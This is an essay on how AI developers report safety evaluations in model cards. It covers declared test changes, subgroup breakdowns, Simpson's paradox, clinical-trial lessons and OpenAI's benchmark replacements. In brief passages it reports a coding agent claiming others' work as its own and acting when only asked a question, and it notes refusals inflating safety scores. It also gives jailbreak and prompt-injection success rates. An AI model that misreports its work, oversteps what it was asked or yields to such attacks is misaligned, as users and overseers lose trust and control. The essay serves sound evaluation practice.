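The researchers tried the form on three models, using the documents they could find. For OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they found a single safety score, 80.6, which averaged six datasets, so readers couldn't tell how the model did on toxicity or bias. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found no safety results and wrote "N.A." in the safety row.

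An "N.A." in a standard place is useful because a buyer will notice it and can ask why it is there, but it doesn't show whether the developer never ran the test or withheld the result. A form that allows a single average for all of safety, such as the OLMo figure, will also make a very incomplete report look finished.

Despite the similar name, *Evaluation Cards*, from June 2026, takes the opposite approach. It argues that filling in forms by hand duplicates work and that developers have rarely adopted them. Its software collects results from existing public sources, identifies when different names refer to the same model or test, and displays everything in one format. At launch it held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For each result, readers can see whether they have enough information to rerun the test, how well documented the benchmark is, who reported the score and whether other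 sources agree, but the system gives no grades.

Collecting results in one place showed problems that no single card would reveal. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For 98.2% of all pairings of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported results. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairings, and for these the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers supplied none. Where several organisations had published the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on the source. Most of these results concern general ability, but there is no obvious reason to expect safety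 scores to be less sensitive to the settings.

Neither format reveals a test that a developer ran and never published. Software that gathers public results cannot find one, and *Evaluation Cards* leaves decisions made before testing to preregistration systems. It has a field for linking to a registered plan, but that field was empty throughout the collection. A developer filling in an *EvalCards* template would know about its unpublished tests, but the template has nowhere to list them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* comes closest to revealing such tests, because it requires developers to mention any other important evidence behind their conclusions. Its sample answer refers to internal tests of 12 threat scenarios that are too sensitive to describe. But the developer decides what counts as important, as researchers did with harms before 2025.

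### A table of planned and reported tests

Based on CONSORT's rule on declared changes, the developer could list near the front of the card every test it planned and every test it added, with what happened to each. The invented example below continues the case of Models A and B. Its last two columns follow the instructions in *CONSORT-SPI 2018 Explanation and Elaboration*.

| Test | Status | Result for Model B | Change and reason | Decided before seeing results? |
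|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, single messages | Reported | 5.4% unsafe (Model A: 5.0%) | None | – |
| Harmful requests, whole conversations | Changed | 11% unsafe | 10 turns instead of 20, because the simulated user started repeating itself in a pilot | Yes |
| Conversations about self-harm | Changed | 88% appropriate (79% under the planned rubric) | New rubric, because two clinicians found that the old one penalised safe answers | No |
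| Older set of jailbreaks | Dropped | Not run | Model A already withstood more than 99% of them | Yes |
| Political even-handedness | Dropped | 71% even-handed on the 120 prompts completed | The grader disagreed with human judges in a third of cases | No |
| Hidden instructions in web pages | New | 7% of attacks succeeded | A customer reported such an attack during testing | Yes |

A reader in a hurry could go straight to the rows marked "No". The developer adopted the new rubric after seeing the lower self-harm score, and the new rubric raised that score by nine points. The clinicians may well have been right, and the table includes both figures so readers can judge for themselves. In an ordinary card, the developer could print only the 88%. The even-handedness score might be worthless if the grader was that unreliable, but readers still learn that the test exists and can look for it in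 the next card.

The table's weakness is that the developer chooses which tests to list in the first column. If it ran fifteen tests and lists six, the table will look just as complete. Schulz and colleagues foresaw a similar problem in medicine, where some authors might report what a checklist calls for instead of what they did. They advised checking papers against protocols and registries. That is a strong argument for having both a registered plan and a fixed format, since outsiders can check the table against the plan, and ordinary readers can use the table without studying the plan. A developer that has registered nothing could still start the list with every test from its previous card, which anyone can look up.

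## Whether safety figures should be broken down by group

Suppose a model card says that Model B answered 5.4% of harmful requests unsafely. Even if the developer registered that test and ran it as planned, the figure may pool ten types of harm and four languages. A school that worries mainly about self-harm, or a company whose customers write in Turkish, can't tell from that figure how safe the model would be for its users.

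Mitchell and colleagues built their model card around breakdowns by group, but statisticians who work on clinical trials are much warier of such breakdowns. If researchers divide patients in enough ways, they will find a group in which the treatment seems to fail, or to work unusually well, purely by chance.

### Totals that improve while the model gets worse

A developer might test two models on ten types of harm, with 100 prompts for each. The old model gives unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts of every type, or 50 out of 1,000. The new model gives unsafe answers to 3% of the prompts for nine of the types but 15% for self-harm, or 42 out of 1,000 (27 plus 15). The developer can truthfully report that unsafe answers fell from 5.0% to 4.2%, even though the rate for self-harm tripled.

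The total falls because nine small improvements (18 fewer unsafe answers) outweigh one large deterioration (10 more). Some people might accept that trade, but they would need to know about it. An average also counts every unsafe answer equally, whether it contains a crude insult or a method of suicide.

The overall figure can improve even when the model gets worse in every group. This can happen when the developer changes the mix of easy and hard prompts between releases, as in the next example.

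| Unsafe answers | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5 of 500 (1%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) |
| New model | 18 of 900 (2%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

The new model does worse on both easy and hard prompts, yet its overall failure rate is less than half the old model's. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group can reverse in the total if the groups make up different shares of each total. Hard prompts were half of the old test but only a tenth of the new one.

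Testing both models on the same mix of prompts removes the paradox, because the new model then does worse whichever mix is used. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, it would score 13.5% against the old model's 10.5%. With nine easy prompts to each hard one, it would score 4.3% against 2.9%. A developer that retests the old model on the new prompts therefore avoids the problem within a single card, but the problem remains for a reader who compares this year's card with last year's. This makes Anthropic's warning that its figures for older models may differ from those in earlier cards useful.

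In the self-harm example, both models answered the same number of prompts of each type, so keeping the mix fixed would not have helped. Only a breakdown by type of harm would have shown what happened.

### Differences between tests, languages and kinds of input

A buyer who sees only average safety scores may think two models are about equally safe when they have very different weaknesses. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...*, tested seven models that were current in January. Across five text benchmarks, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL averaged 80.19% safe answers and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 averaged 82.09%. But Qwen3-VL scored 96.67% on a set of forbidden requests and only 45% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, while Doubao 1.8 scored 75% and 71% on the same two tests.

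The 45% comes from 100 questions, so its margin of error is about 10 points. The team had also used another Qwen model to remove easy questions, which may have left the questions hardest for Qwen models and so put Qwen3-VL at a disadvantage. Neither point seems likely to explain the whole gap.

The largest difference was between languages. Under one type of jailbreak, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered safely 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but Ma and colleagues picked this case from tests of 30 attacks on five models, so it doesn't show how much less safe Grok is in Chinese generally.

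Comparisons between languages are also unreliable if the prompts differ. All five text models scored 12 to 16 points lower on Flames, a Chinese benchmark, than on ALERT, an English one. The models could be less safe in Chinese, or Flames could contain harder prompts. To separate these explanations, a tester needs the same prompts in both languages, preferably with a native speaker checking that the translations are equally natural and harmful.

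The report's "multilingual safety" scores measure how well each model judges whether other people's text is safe, as a content moderator would, in up to 18 languages. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed unsafe text and false alarms. On a general set of prompts, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in every language. On prompts based on regional rules, it ranged from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese, and Doubao 1.8 ranged from 0.20 in Hindi to 0.45 in Chinese. A developer could therefore find large gaps between languages or almost none, depending on which set it used.

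The detailed results also show that the summary probably contains a copying error. The summary gives Grok 4.1 Fast a multilingual score of 45.97%, the lowest of the five models and identical to its regulatory compliance score. Averaging its detailed results gives about 62%, which would put it ahead of Doubao 1.8. The same calculation reproduces the other four models' scores exactly. This discrepancy isn't visible from the summary alone, which is another reason to publish breakdowns.

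The evidence on types of input is harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 responded safely to 54% of attacks in text and 97% of attacks that combined text with images. The two sets of attacks were different, though, and the ones with images may have been weaker. On ordinary benchmarks, its scores for the two types of input were almost the same, 91.59% and 92.14%.

### Aspirin and star signs

A well-known warning about subgroups comes from ISIS-2, a trial of treatments for suspected heart attacks. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, vascular causes had killed 804 of the 8,587 patients assigned to aspirin (9.4%) and 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned to a placebo (11.8%). With so many patients, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

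SHEU's *Astrology aspirin and your heart* says that the journal's editors or reviewers then asked for results by subgroup. Richard Peto, one of the trial's statisticians, objected to searching the data this way. He and his colleagues eventually agreed, but put an analysis by star sign first.

That analysis seemed to show that aspirin did not work for people born under Libra or Gemini. EBCTCG's *Three examples, one hypothetical and two real, of apparent "interactions"*, from a group at Oxford that pools breast cancer trials, reports that 150 Libras and Geminis died on aspirin and 147 on the placebo. Among all the other signs, 654 people died on aspirin and 869 on the placebo. (The table prints 564, but only 654 fits the total of 804.) In an earlier heart trial, ISIS-1, the drug atenolol appeared to cut deaths in the first day or so by 71% among Leos, against an average of 24% for the other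 signs. When the researchers counted deaths over the first week, only Scorpios showed a significant benefit.

False results for plausible subgroups can affect how doctors treat patients. *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large trial of aspirin after minor strokes, in which the drug seemed to help men but not women. Many doctors withheld it from women for years, until later studies did not find the difference. In a trial of surgery to clear a neck artery, researchers checked more than 20 patient characteristics, and patients on low-dose aspirin seemed to benefit less from the operation. When a second trial randomly assigned such patients to low or high doses, the low-dose group did better.

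A treatment that fails overall can also appear to work in a subgroup. The ARTIST trial found that adding radiotherapy to chemotherapy after surgery for stomach cancer made no difference to how long patients stayed free of disease, but it suggested a benefit for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Sherry, Hahn and colleagues (2024) note in *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* that this claim rested on a p-value for that subgroup alone. ARTIST 2, a later trial in patients with affected lymph nodes, found no such benefit.

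### How well trials support their subgroup claims

These cases are memorable partly because they turned out badly, so they don't show how common the problem is. For *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (2012), Sun, Briel and colleagues sampled 469 trials published in core medical journals in 2007. Of the 207 that reported subgroup analyses, 64 included a claim that the treatment's effect on the main outcome differed between groups. The team checked each claim against ten criteria, such as whether the trial's researchers had planned the analysis and whether earlier studies had similar results.

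Only 26 of the 64 claims were clearly prespecified, and only six had a statistically significant result on an interaction test, which directly tests whether the effect differs between groups. Fifty-four claims met four or fewer of the ten criteria. Of the 20 claims that researchers stated firmly, three met more than five. Sun and colleagues could judge only what the trial reports contained, and they concede that nobody has properly tested whether the criteria identify true claims. But it's hard to see why a sound claim would fail most of them.

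More recent cancer trials do no better. Sherry and colleagues examined 379 trials published between 2004 and 2020, with 4,148 subgroup comparisons. Testing each comparison at the 5% level would produce about 200 significant results even if no real differences existed, but only one trial corrected for this. Trial investigators made 101 claims that a treatment worked differently in different groups, and Sherry and colleagues rated 94 of these as having low or very low credibility.

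Trials that missed their main goal also ran about two more subgroup comparisons on average, and when they claimed a subgroup difference, they were more likely to have skipped the interaction test. This is consistent with some researchers searching subgroups for a favorable result after the main one failed, although the review can't establish their motives. A developer with a disappointing overall score would be similarly tempted to lead with the languages in which its model improved.

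Awareness of the problem hasn't reliably improved practice. *No improvement in the reporting of clinical trial subgroup effects* (Gabler, Duan and colleagues, 2016) examined 437 trials in five leading journals. Among those that reported subgroups, the share using appropriate methods, including a formal interaction test, fell from 77% in 2007 to 63% in 2013–14.

### Testing whether groups really differ

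A common mistake is to test each group separately and compare which results are significant. EBCTCG illustrates this with an imaginary trial that divides patients by whether they were born on an odd or even date. Among those with odd birthdays, 22 of 500 die on the treatment and 38 of 500 without it, a significant difference. Among those with even birthdays, the figures are 18 and 22, which is not significant. Chance alone would produce a difference between the groups at least this large about one time in eight, so these results are weak evidence that the treatment works only for people with odd birthdays.

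An interaction test compares the two effects with each other. If *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the changes in two separate groups, and SE<sub>1</sub> and SE<sub>2</sub> are their standard errors, then

*z* = (*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) / √(SE<sub>1</sub>² + SE<sub>2</sub>²)

If the true changes are equal, *z* will be beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time. In the self-harm example, the unsafe rate rose by 10 points (standard error 4.2) for self-harm and fell by 2 points (standard error 0.9) for the other nine types together. The difference between these changes is 12 points (standard error 4.3), so *z* is 2.8. If the true changes were equal, a value at least that far from zero would occur about 0.5% of the time.

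Self-harm was the worst of ten types, so its deterioration is weaker evidence than it looks. The Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, and by that standard the result is borderline.

Star signs are an even clearer example of why the number of comparisons matters. Based on the published figures, the difference between Libras and Geminis combined and everyone else has a *z* of about 3 and a p-value of roughly 0.002. This would be strong evidence if the researchers had predicted it. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of twelve, so the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0008, which the result does not meet.

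Bonferroni, the simplest correction and one of the strictest, limits the chance of any false alarm. Some alternatives instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the groups a tester flags. Another approach, shrinkage, moves each group's figure towards the overall one, and moves the smallest groups' figures the most because chance affects them most. Every correction makes real differences harder to detect.

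ICEMAN combines the interaction test with other evidence. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, reduced 36 criteria from earlier work to five questions for a single trial. The right-hand column below gives the answers for aspirin and star signs. The first answer comes from the ICEMAN manual, and the others follow its instructions.

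| Question | Best answer | Aspirin and star signs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict which group would benefit more? | Yes, in a protocol written beforehand | No |
| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | A related trial found it too | No |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | p-value of 0.005 or less | Yes, about 0.002 |
| Did they test few characteristics, or correct for the number? | Three or fewer, or a correction | No, they chose from 66 pairs of signs |
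| If the characteristic is a number, such as age, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | They used the full range | Does not apply |

The user then rates the claim's credibility in one of four bands, from very low (less than a 25% chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). Two clear failures usually limit a claim to the second-lowest band, however small its p-value. Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary and that their own group argued about them. They also don't know how often claims in each band turn out to be true, because researchers rarely try to replicate subgroup findings.

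A result of zero failures in a small group also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a model gives no unsafe answers to 60 prompts in Thai. If its true unsafe rate were 5%, the chance of 60 safe answers in a row would be 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%. The test can't rule out a rate of nearly 5%, even though the card would show 0%. After *n* prompts without a failure, the highest rate that the test can't rule out is about 3 divided by *n*. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 prompts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. These limits apply only if the prompts resemble what Thai speakers send, which a larger test doesn't guarantee.

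### Why safety tests need different defaults

In a trial, researchers mainly worry about claiming a benefit that isn't there. If a subgroup claim has low credibility, Schandelmaier and colleagues recommend using the overall result for every group. That makes sense for aspirin, since a drug that works for most people probably also works for people born under Gemini. In a safety test, the same rule would mean using the overall unsafe rate of 4.2% for self-harm because the evidence for 15% was only borderline.

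Corrections for many comparisons also make real differences harder to detect. Suppose a model's unsafe rate in one group really doubles, from 5% to 10%. The table gives the approximate chance that a test would detect the increase, first at the usual 5% significance threshold and then with a Bonferroni correction for ten groups.

| Prompts per model in the group | Chance of detection, no correction | Chance of detection, corrected for ten groups |
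|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 7% |
| 400 | 77% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 93% |

With 100 prompts, a developer that follows good trial practice would miss the doubling 93% of the time. It could then truthfully write that it found "no significant difference between groups". ICEMAN does not guard against this, because Schandelmaier and colleagues designed it to judge claims that groups differ, and they say that claims of no difference would need other criteria. In a model card, the worrying claim may well be that the model performs equally well in every language.

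The table also shows a solution, which is to run more prompts. Researchers can't recruit another 900 heart attack patients born under Gemini once a trial is over, but a developer can often run another 900 prompts overnight. The developer can also give both models the same prompts, whereas each patient in a trial usually gets only one of the treatments. Comparing the models prompt by prompt usually narrows the margin of error. Replication rarely happens in medicine, but a developer may be able to do it in a day.

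Some tests are harder to enlarge. Experts have to write realistic conversations about suicide, and a Hindi test needs people who can judge answers in Hindi. Anthropic's score for Fable 5 in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm had a margin of error of 14 points either way, which is about what a test of 50 conversations would give. Halving that margin would take about 200 conversations.

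Groups in a safety test also tend to differ for understandable reasons. A model that has had most of its safety training in English could easily be less safe in Thai, whereas nobody has a sensible theory of why aspirin would fail people born under Gemini. A surprising score for a language therefore deserves more belief than a surprising result for a star sign. Trials have real subgroup differences too. In CRASH-2, a trial of tranexamic acid for badly injured patients, the drug reduced deaths from bleeding by 32% when doctors gave it within an hour of injury, but appeared to increase them by 44% when they gave it after three hours. The manual gives this finding moderate credibility. A hospital that looked only at the overall benefit might harm patients who arrive late.

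The interaction test is also narrower than many readers of a model card need, because it only checks whether results differ between groups. A school, for example, wants to know how often the model gives unsafe answers about self-harm. A 15% rate matters to the school whether or not the rate for violence is different. Developers can publish each group's rate, with its margin of error, without claiming that the groups differ. They need an interaction test when they claim that the model improved more in one language than another, or that a problem is confined to one type of harm.

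False alarms can still do harm. If a developer responds to a chance result by making its model more cautious about self-harm, the model may end up refusing to talk to people in distress, much as doctors withheld a useful drug from women. A reasonable compromise is to flag possible problems at a lenient threshold, then retest the flagged groups on new prompts before drawing conclusions.

### Reporting the worst group

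Some people would use the worst group's result as the headline figure, so that a developer could not offset a failure in one group with successes in others. In the self-harm example, the headline figure would have risen from 5% to 15% instead of falling from 5.0% to 4.2%. The worst group's result is much closer to what a careful reader would want to know.

But the worst of several scores partly reflects bad luck. If a model's true unsafe rate is 5% for all ten types of harm, and each is tested with 100 prompts, the worst type will on average score about 8.6%. With 1,000 prompts each, it will score about 6.1%. Adding groups also raises the worst score on average. A developer that tests 18 languages will therefore tend to look worse than one that tests three, and may be tempted to merge the smaller languages into one category called "other".

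An average can also hide a model's weakness to particular attacks. Ma and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 gave safe responses 54% of the time across 30 jailbreaks, but it withstood all 30 for only 6 of 100 harmful requests. Both figures are useful, but the 6% better reflects the risk from a determined attacker, who needs only one method that works. That figure would probably have been lower if the team had tried 60 jailbreaks. Worst-case figures for two models are comparable only if both models were tested on the same attacks or groups.

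Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), researchers at the advertising technology company Criteo, show in *Position* that the worst-group figure also depends heavily on the prompts. They asked one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for four kinds of writing about Christian and Muslim men and women in four jobs, and counted how many of its 3,200 answers contained words associated with stereotypes.

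| Kind of writing | Share of answers with stereotype words, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|
| Description of a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continuation of a story | 23% |
| Notes on a workplace incident | 13% |
| Memo from a personnel department | 4% |

When the team pooled the four kinds of writing, the four groups of people had nearly the same rates. In the stories, all four rates were above 5%, so an auditor who used 5% as the limit would fail the model after testing it on stories but pass it after testing it on memos. The type of writing apparently mattered more than the religion or gender of the person described, so a card that split results only by religion and gender would have missed the main problem.

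### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that developers publish a Fairness Card with each model or product they make fairness claims about. The most relevant of the card's eight required fields cover which groups and combinations of groups the developer tested, how it assigned people or prompts to those groups, the exact prompts and settings, and the thresholds for passing, which the developer must register in advance or justify. A card for a commercial product must also cover the product's filters and standing instructions, because these can change how the model treats people.

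Many safety tests count a refusal as a safe answer. If a model refused ordinary medical questions more often in Arabic than in English, its safety score for Arabic might rise even though it was less useful to Arabic speakers. A Fairness Card has a field for each group's refusal rate, so readers can see when a better safety score comes from more refusals. The model in the team's own experiment almost never refused, so the experiment doesn't show how large these gaps are in practice.

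The requirement to cover combinations of groups is harder to meet. Anthropic's 16 policy areas and seven languages make 112 combinations. A test with 4,000 prompts would have about 36 for each, and a perfect score on 36 prompts is compatible with a true unsafe rate of 8%. Even if the combinations didn't differ, five or six of them would look unusual at the 5% level. Developers would do better to choose in advance a few combinations that matter, such as self-harm in each major language, and test each with enough prompts to get an informative result.

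Critics might say that such a card would encourage box-ticking and make disputed measures look objective. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises what developers disclose and leaves open what counts as fair. This partly answers the criticism, but they also admit that a developer could pick flattering prompts and still fill in every field. A developer that chose the personnel memos would have a complete card and a worst-group rate of 4%. Readers could at least see from the card that the developer had tested nothing else, provided they knew what else it could have tested. The proposal therefore works best when the developer hasn't chosen the groups and prompt types after seeing the results.

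### How to publish a breakdown

Developers should fix the groups before testing and keep them the same from one card to the next. They can add a language or a type of harm when there is a reason to, but if they drop or merge any groups, they should report the change in the card and explain why. Similarly, the ISIS-2 protocol listed seven subgroup analyses and identified the most important as the effect of streptokinase by how long after the onset of pain patients entered the trial. Because these analyses were planned in advance, readers can give their results more weight than the trial's results by star sign.

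If a model card breaks down safety figures by group, it should include every group tested. A reader who sees only the figure for self-harm can't tell whether it was the only group tested or the worst of ten. Each figure needs the number of prompts and a margin of error, so that readers don't mistake 0 failures out of 60 for proof of safety. The card should also state the mix of prompts behind any total, including the share of hard ones, and use the same mix when comparing two models. An equal number of prompts for each type of harm is easier to understand, while a mix based on real use better reflects what users will encounter. Either is fine if the developer chose it beforehand.

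A developer that finds an unexpected pattern should label it exploratory and retest it on new prompts. The published results for the self-harm example might look like this, with an invented retest added. The nine types with identical results share a row to save space, but a real card would list them separately.

| Type of harm | Prompts per model | Old model, unsafe | New model, unsafe | Change in points (95% margin) |
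|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine other types | 100 | 5% | 3% | −2 (± 5.4) |
| Self-harm, planned test | 100 | 5% | 15% | +10 (± 8.2) |
| Total, equal mix of ten types | 1,000 | 5.0% | 4.2% | −0.8 (± 1.8) |
| Self-harm, retest on new prompts | 900 | 5% | 11% | +6 (± 2.5) |

Given the margins of error, the improvements in the total and in each of the nine types could be due to chance. The deterioration on self-harm is real, but probably smaller than it first appeared. This is common when a tester follows up the worst of several groups, because chance has usually made the worst result look somewhat worse than it is. The developer should publish both self-harm results and use the 11% as its estimate, since it retested self-harm because the first result was so high.

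## The case for letting developers choose and change their measures

In July 2025, OpenAI reported that its new ChatGPT agent scored 100% in six of eight categories on its standard test of harmful requests. It also said it would soon stop publishing results from that test. If a fixed list of measures had been required, every model card since would have included reassuring scores from this test, and readers would have learned almost nothing from them.

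The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that a fixed list of tests can go out of date. Models improve quickly, so a test that separated safe models from unsafe ones last year may give them all full marks this year. New risks also appear between releases, and the people who run the tests are often the first to notice them. If outsiders set the list, developers will spend time producing numbers that no longer mean much, and readers may trust those numbers because the list is official.

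### OpenAI's change of tests in 2025

In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was replacing a test on which recent models scored almost perfectly. The new test, Production Benchmarks, is a set of difficult, realistic conversations that OpenAI still used for GPT-6 Astra. Unlike the old prompts, these conversations run over many turns. OpenAI warned readers to expect lower scores. ChatGPT agent and the older model o3 had scored about the same on the old test, but on the new one the agent gave safe answers to 80.3% of harassment prompts and o3 to 67.2%.

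For a short time, OpenAI published both tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), from August, covers two models that anyone can download and compares them with two older ones. These are the shares of safe answers to requests for help with wrongdoing:

| Model | Violent, old test | Violent, new test | Nonviolent, old test | Nonviolent, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 81.7% | 100% | 69.2% |
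| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 74.4% | 98.3% | 65.6% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 84.5% | 99.1% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 63.3% | 98.3% | 57.3% |

On violent wrongdoing, the old test could not distinguish the four models, while the new one separated the best from the worst by 21 points. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers on nonviolent wrongdoing was 1.7% on the old test and 42.7% on the new one, although the model had not changed.

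San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deprecating Benchmarks* that AI companies have little incentive to retire tests that make their models look good. OpenAI retired such a test anyway, and its published scores fell. A company that only wanted to look safe would probably have kept the old test, although a company that wants to show progress also needs a test with room for improvement.

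The new scores can make a model look less safe than it is in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave unsafe answers to 17.8% of the difficult harassment prompts. The same card estimates, from a sample of ordinary traffic, that about 0.056% of the model's responses might break the harassment policy, a rate some 300 times lower. A reader who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the model.

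### What readers could no longer compare

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports results from only the new test, so readers can't compare GPT-5.1 with an older model unless OpenAI also ran the new test on that model.

Readers might accept that loss in exchange for a better series of scores, but the new series has problems of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) both include new scores for older models. The table shows the results for nonviolent wrongdoing, a category that OpenAI renamed slightly after November.

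| Date of card | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 85.3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | 65.6% | 83.2% | 92.1% |
| May 2026 | 90.7% | 94.7% | 92.7% |

According to the March card, GPT-5.3 Instant gave about three-quarters fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.1 Instant. According to the May card, it gave only about a fifth fewer, and it did slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Instant. Both cards warn that scores for older models come from the latest versions of those models and "may vary slightly", but GPT-5.1 Instant's score on this test moved by 25 points between March and May. Its scores in the other comparable categories moved by less than 5 points, which suggests that something about this test changed, though neither card explains what.

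The model may also have changed. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 identifies the tested models only by general names, while programmers can choose among dated versions, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Outsiders therefore can't tell which version produced the scores.

In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI says readers should generally not compare its latest results with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. The advice is honest, but it leaves readers with only the comparisons OpenAI chooses to print.

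### How to retire a test openly

San Joaquin and colleagues show that a developer can replace a test without leaving readers to guess why. They list seven reasons for retiring a benchmark. It may be too easy, or models may have seen the questions in training. It may contain too many errors, as in the benchmark MMLU, where one review found mistakes in 57% of the virology questions. The other reasons are unbalanced data, a task that no longer matters, outdated assumptions, and words or labels whose meaning has shifted.

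The proposed procedure for retiring a benchmark has three steps. The people responsible for the benchmark first assess it against the list. They then publish a report that gives their reasons, names a replacement if there is one, sets a timetable and explains how to interpret past scores. Finally, they notify users, preferably where they first published the benchmark. They can also retire only the faulty part and give the corrected benchmark a new version number. If a benchmark's makers have abandoned it or won't act, a government body such as the European Commission's AI Office could retire it, with a right of appeal.

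OpenAI's 2025 change meets much of this standard, because the company gave a sound reason, named the replacement and announced the change before making it. But it did not use version numbers. If the cards had labelled the nonviolent test "version 2" in March and "version 3" in May, readers would have known that the scores for GPT-5.1 Instant were not comparable. An unchanged label would have led them to suspect that the model caused the difference in scores.

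The May card also explains two changes well, in only two sentences. OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" categories because they overlapped, and it renamed "violence" as "gore" while stating that the test had not changed.

### New risks and unexpected findings

Developers also need to be able to add tests, which a process for retiring old ones doesn't cover, however well it is run. In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for signs of psychosis or mania and for unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as part of work with more than 170 mental health experts. On the mental health test, the August version of GPT-5 Instant gave acceptable answers 25.1% of the time and the October version 94.4%. The August score is low partly because the test is hard. A developer held to the list of tests in use that summer would have had no reason to publish either score.

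A list of measures set in advance can't cover problems that nobody expects. While studying GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, OpenAI sorted the transcripts its monitor had flagged and found that the model sometimes treated existing work as its own or acted when the user had only asked a question. A rule against adding to the list would keep such findings out of the model card.

However, no serious proposal bans additions. CONSORT and PREP-Eval both let researchers add or change measures if they disclose the change. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile* (Nosek and colleagues, 2019) defends registration as a way to separate planned from unplanned work, and both can go in the same report. New risks are therefore a good reason to reject a closed list of measures, but not to drop the requirement that developers declare changes.

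Labelling an analysis as unplanned matters most when it explains away a bad result. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hateful content, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the test had wrongly penalised the model for translating hateful text, which OpenAI's policy allows. It rightly left the low score in the table and put the explanation underneath, but a reader would still want to know how GPT-5.4 had handled the same translation requests, and whether anyone looked for similar test faults in the categories where GPT-5.5 did well.

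### Release dates and models used inside the company

Another objection concerns timing. Companies are usually in a hurry to release a model, so if a requirement blocks the release, staff will be under pressure to finish it on time whatever the quality. Safety researchers may also spend those weeks on paperwork instead of more useful work. And a card tied to public release doesn't cover a more capable model that staff have been using for months, though much of the risk may come from such models, which could be stolen or cause harm inside the company.

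People who make this objection often want more disclosure, and on a different schedule. They suggest a report every quarter, or within a month of each release, with extra reporting on any internal model that is well ahead of the public ones. But readers would sometimes be relying on results from the previous model, which are useful only while models improve slowly enough for last quarter's results to indicate this quarter's risks.

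OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra gives the objection some support. OpenAI tightened its controls on internal use and required Astra models to pass new alignment tests before staff could use them widely. It described these measures in the Astra card, which it published on the day of the public release.

Developers can change their measures for these reasons and still declare the changes. A developer could publish a short set of core results on release day, when customers are choosing a model, and the full card a month later. Choosing the core results in advance should also reduce the last-minute rush.

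### Secrecy and the incentive not to measure

Two other arguments do count against disclosure itself. First, test details can help people misuse a model. OpenAI left specific attacks and countermeasures out of its section on outside testing of ChatGPT agent to avoid giving attackers "a roadmap". Second, published prompts can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test.

This is a good reason to keep prompts secret, but a developer can announce that it has replaced a test, explain why, and give the scores on both versions without publishing the prompts. If the explanation is also sensitive, an independent party can vouch for it, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows.

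The other argument is that if bad numbers bring bad publicity, developers will stop looking for them. Suppose two companies have models that are equally weak in long conversations about self-harm. One company tests for the problem and publishes a score of 58%, and the other never runs the test. Journalists and customers will probably be harder on the first company, and next year it may decide not to test either. It's difficult to know how often this happens, because there is no record of tests that were never run.

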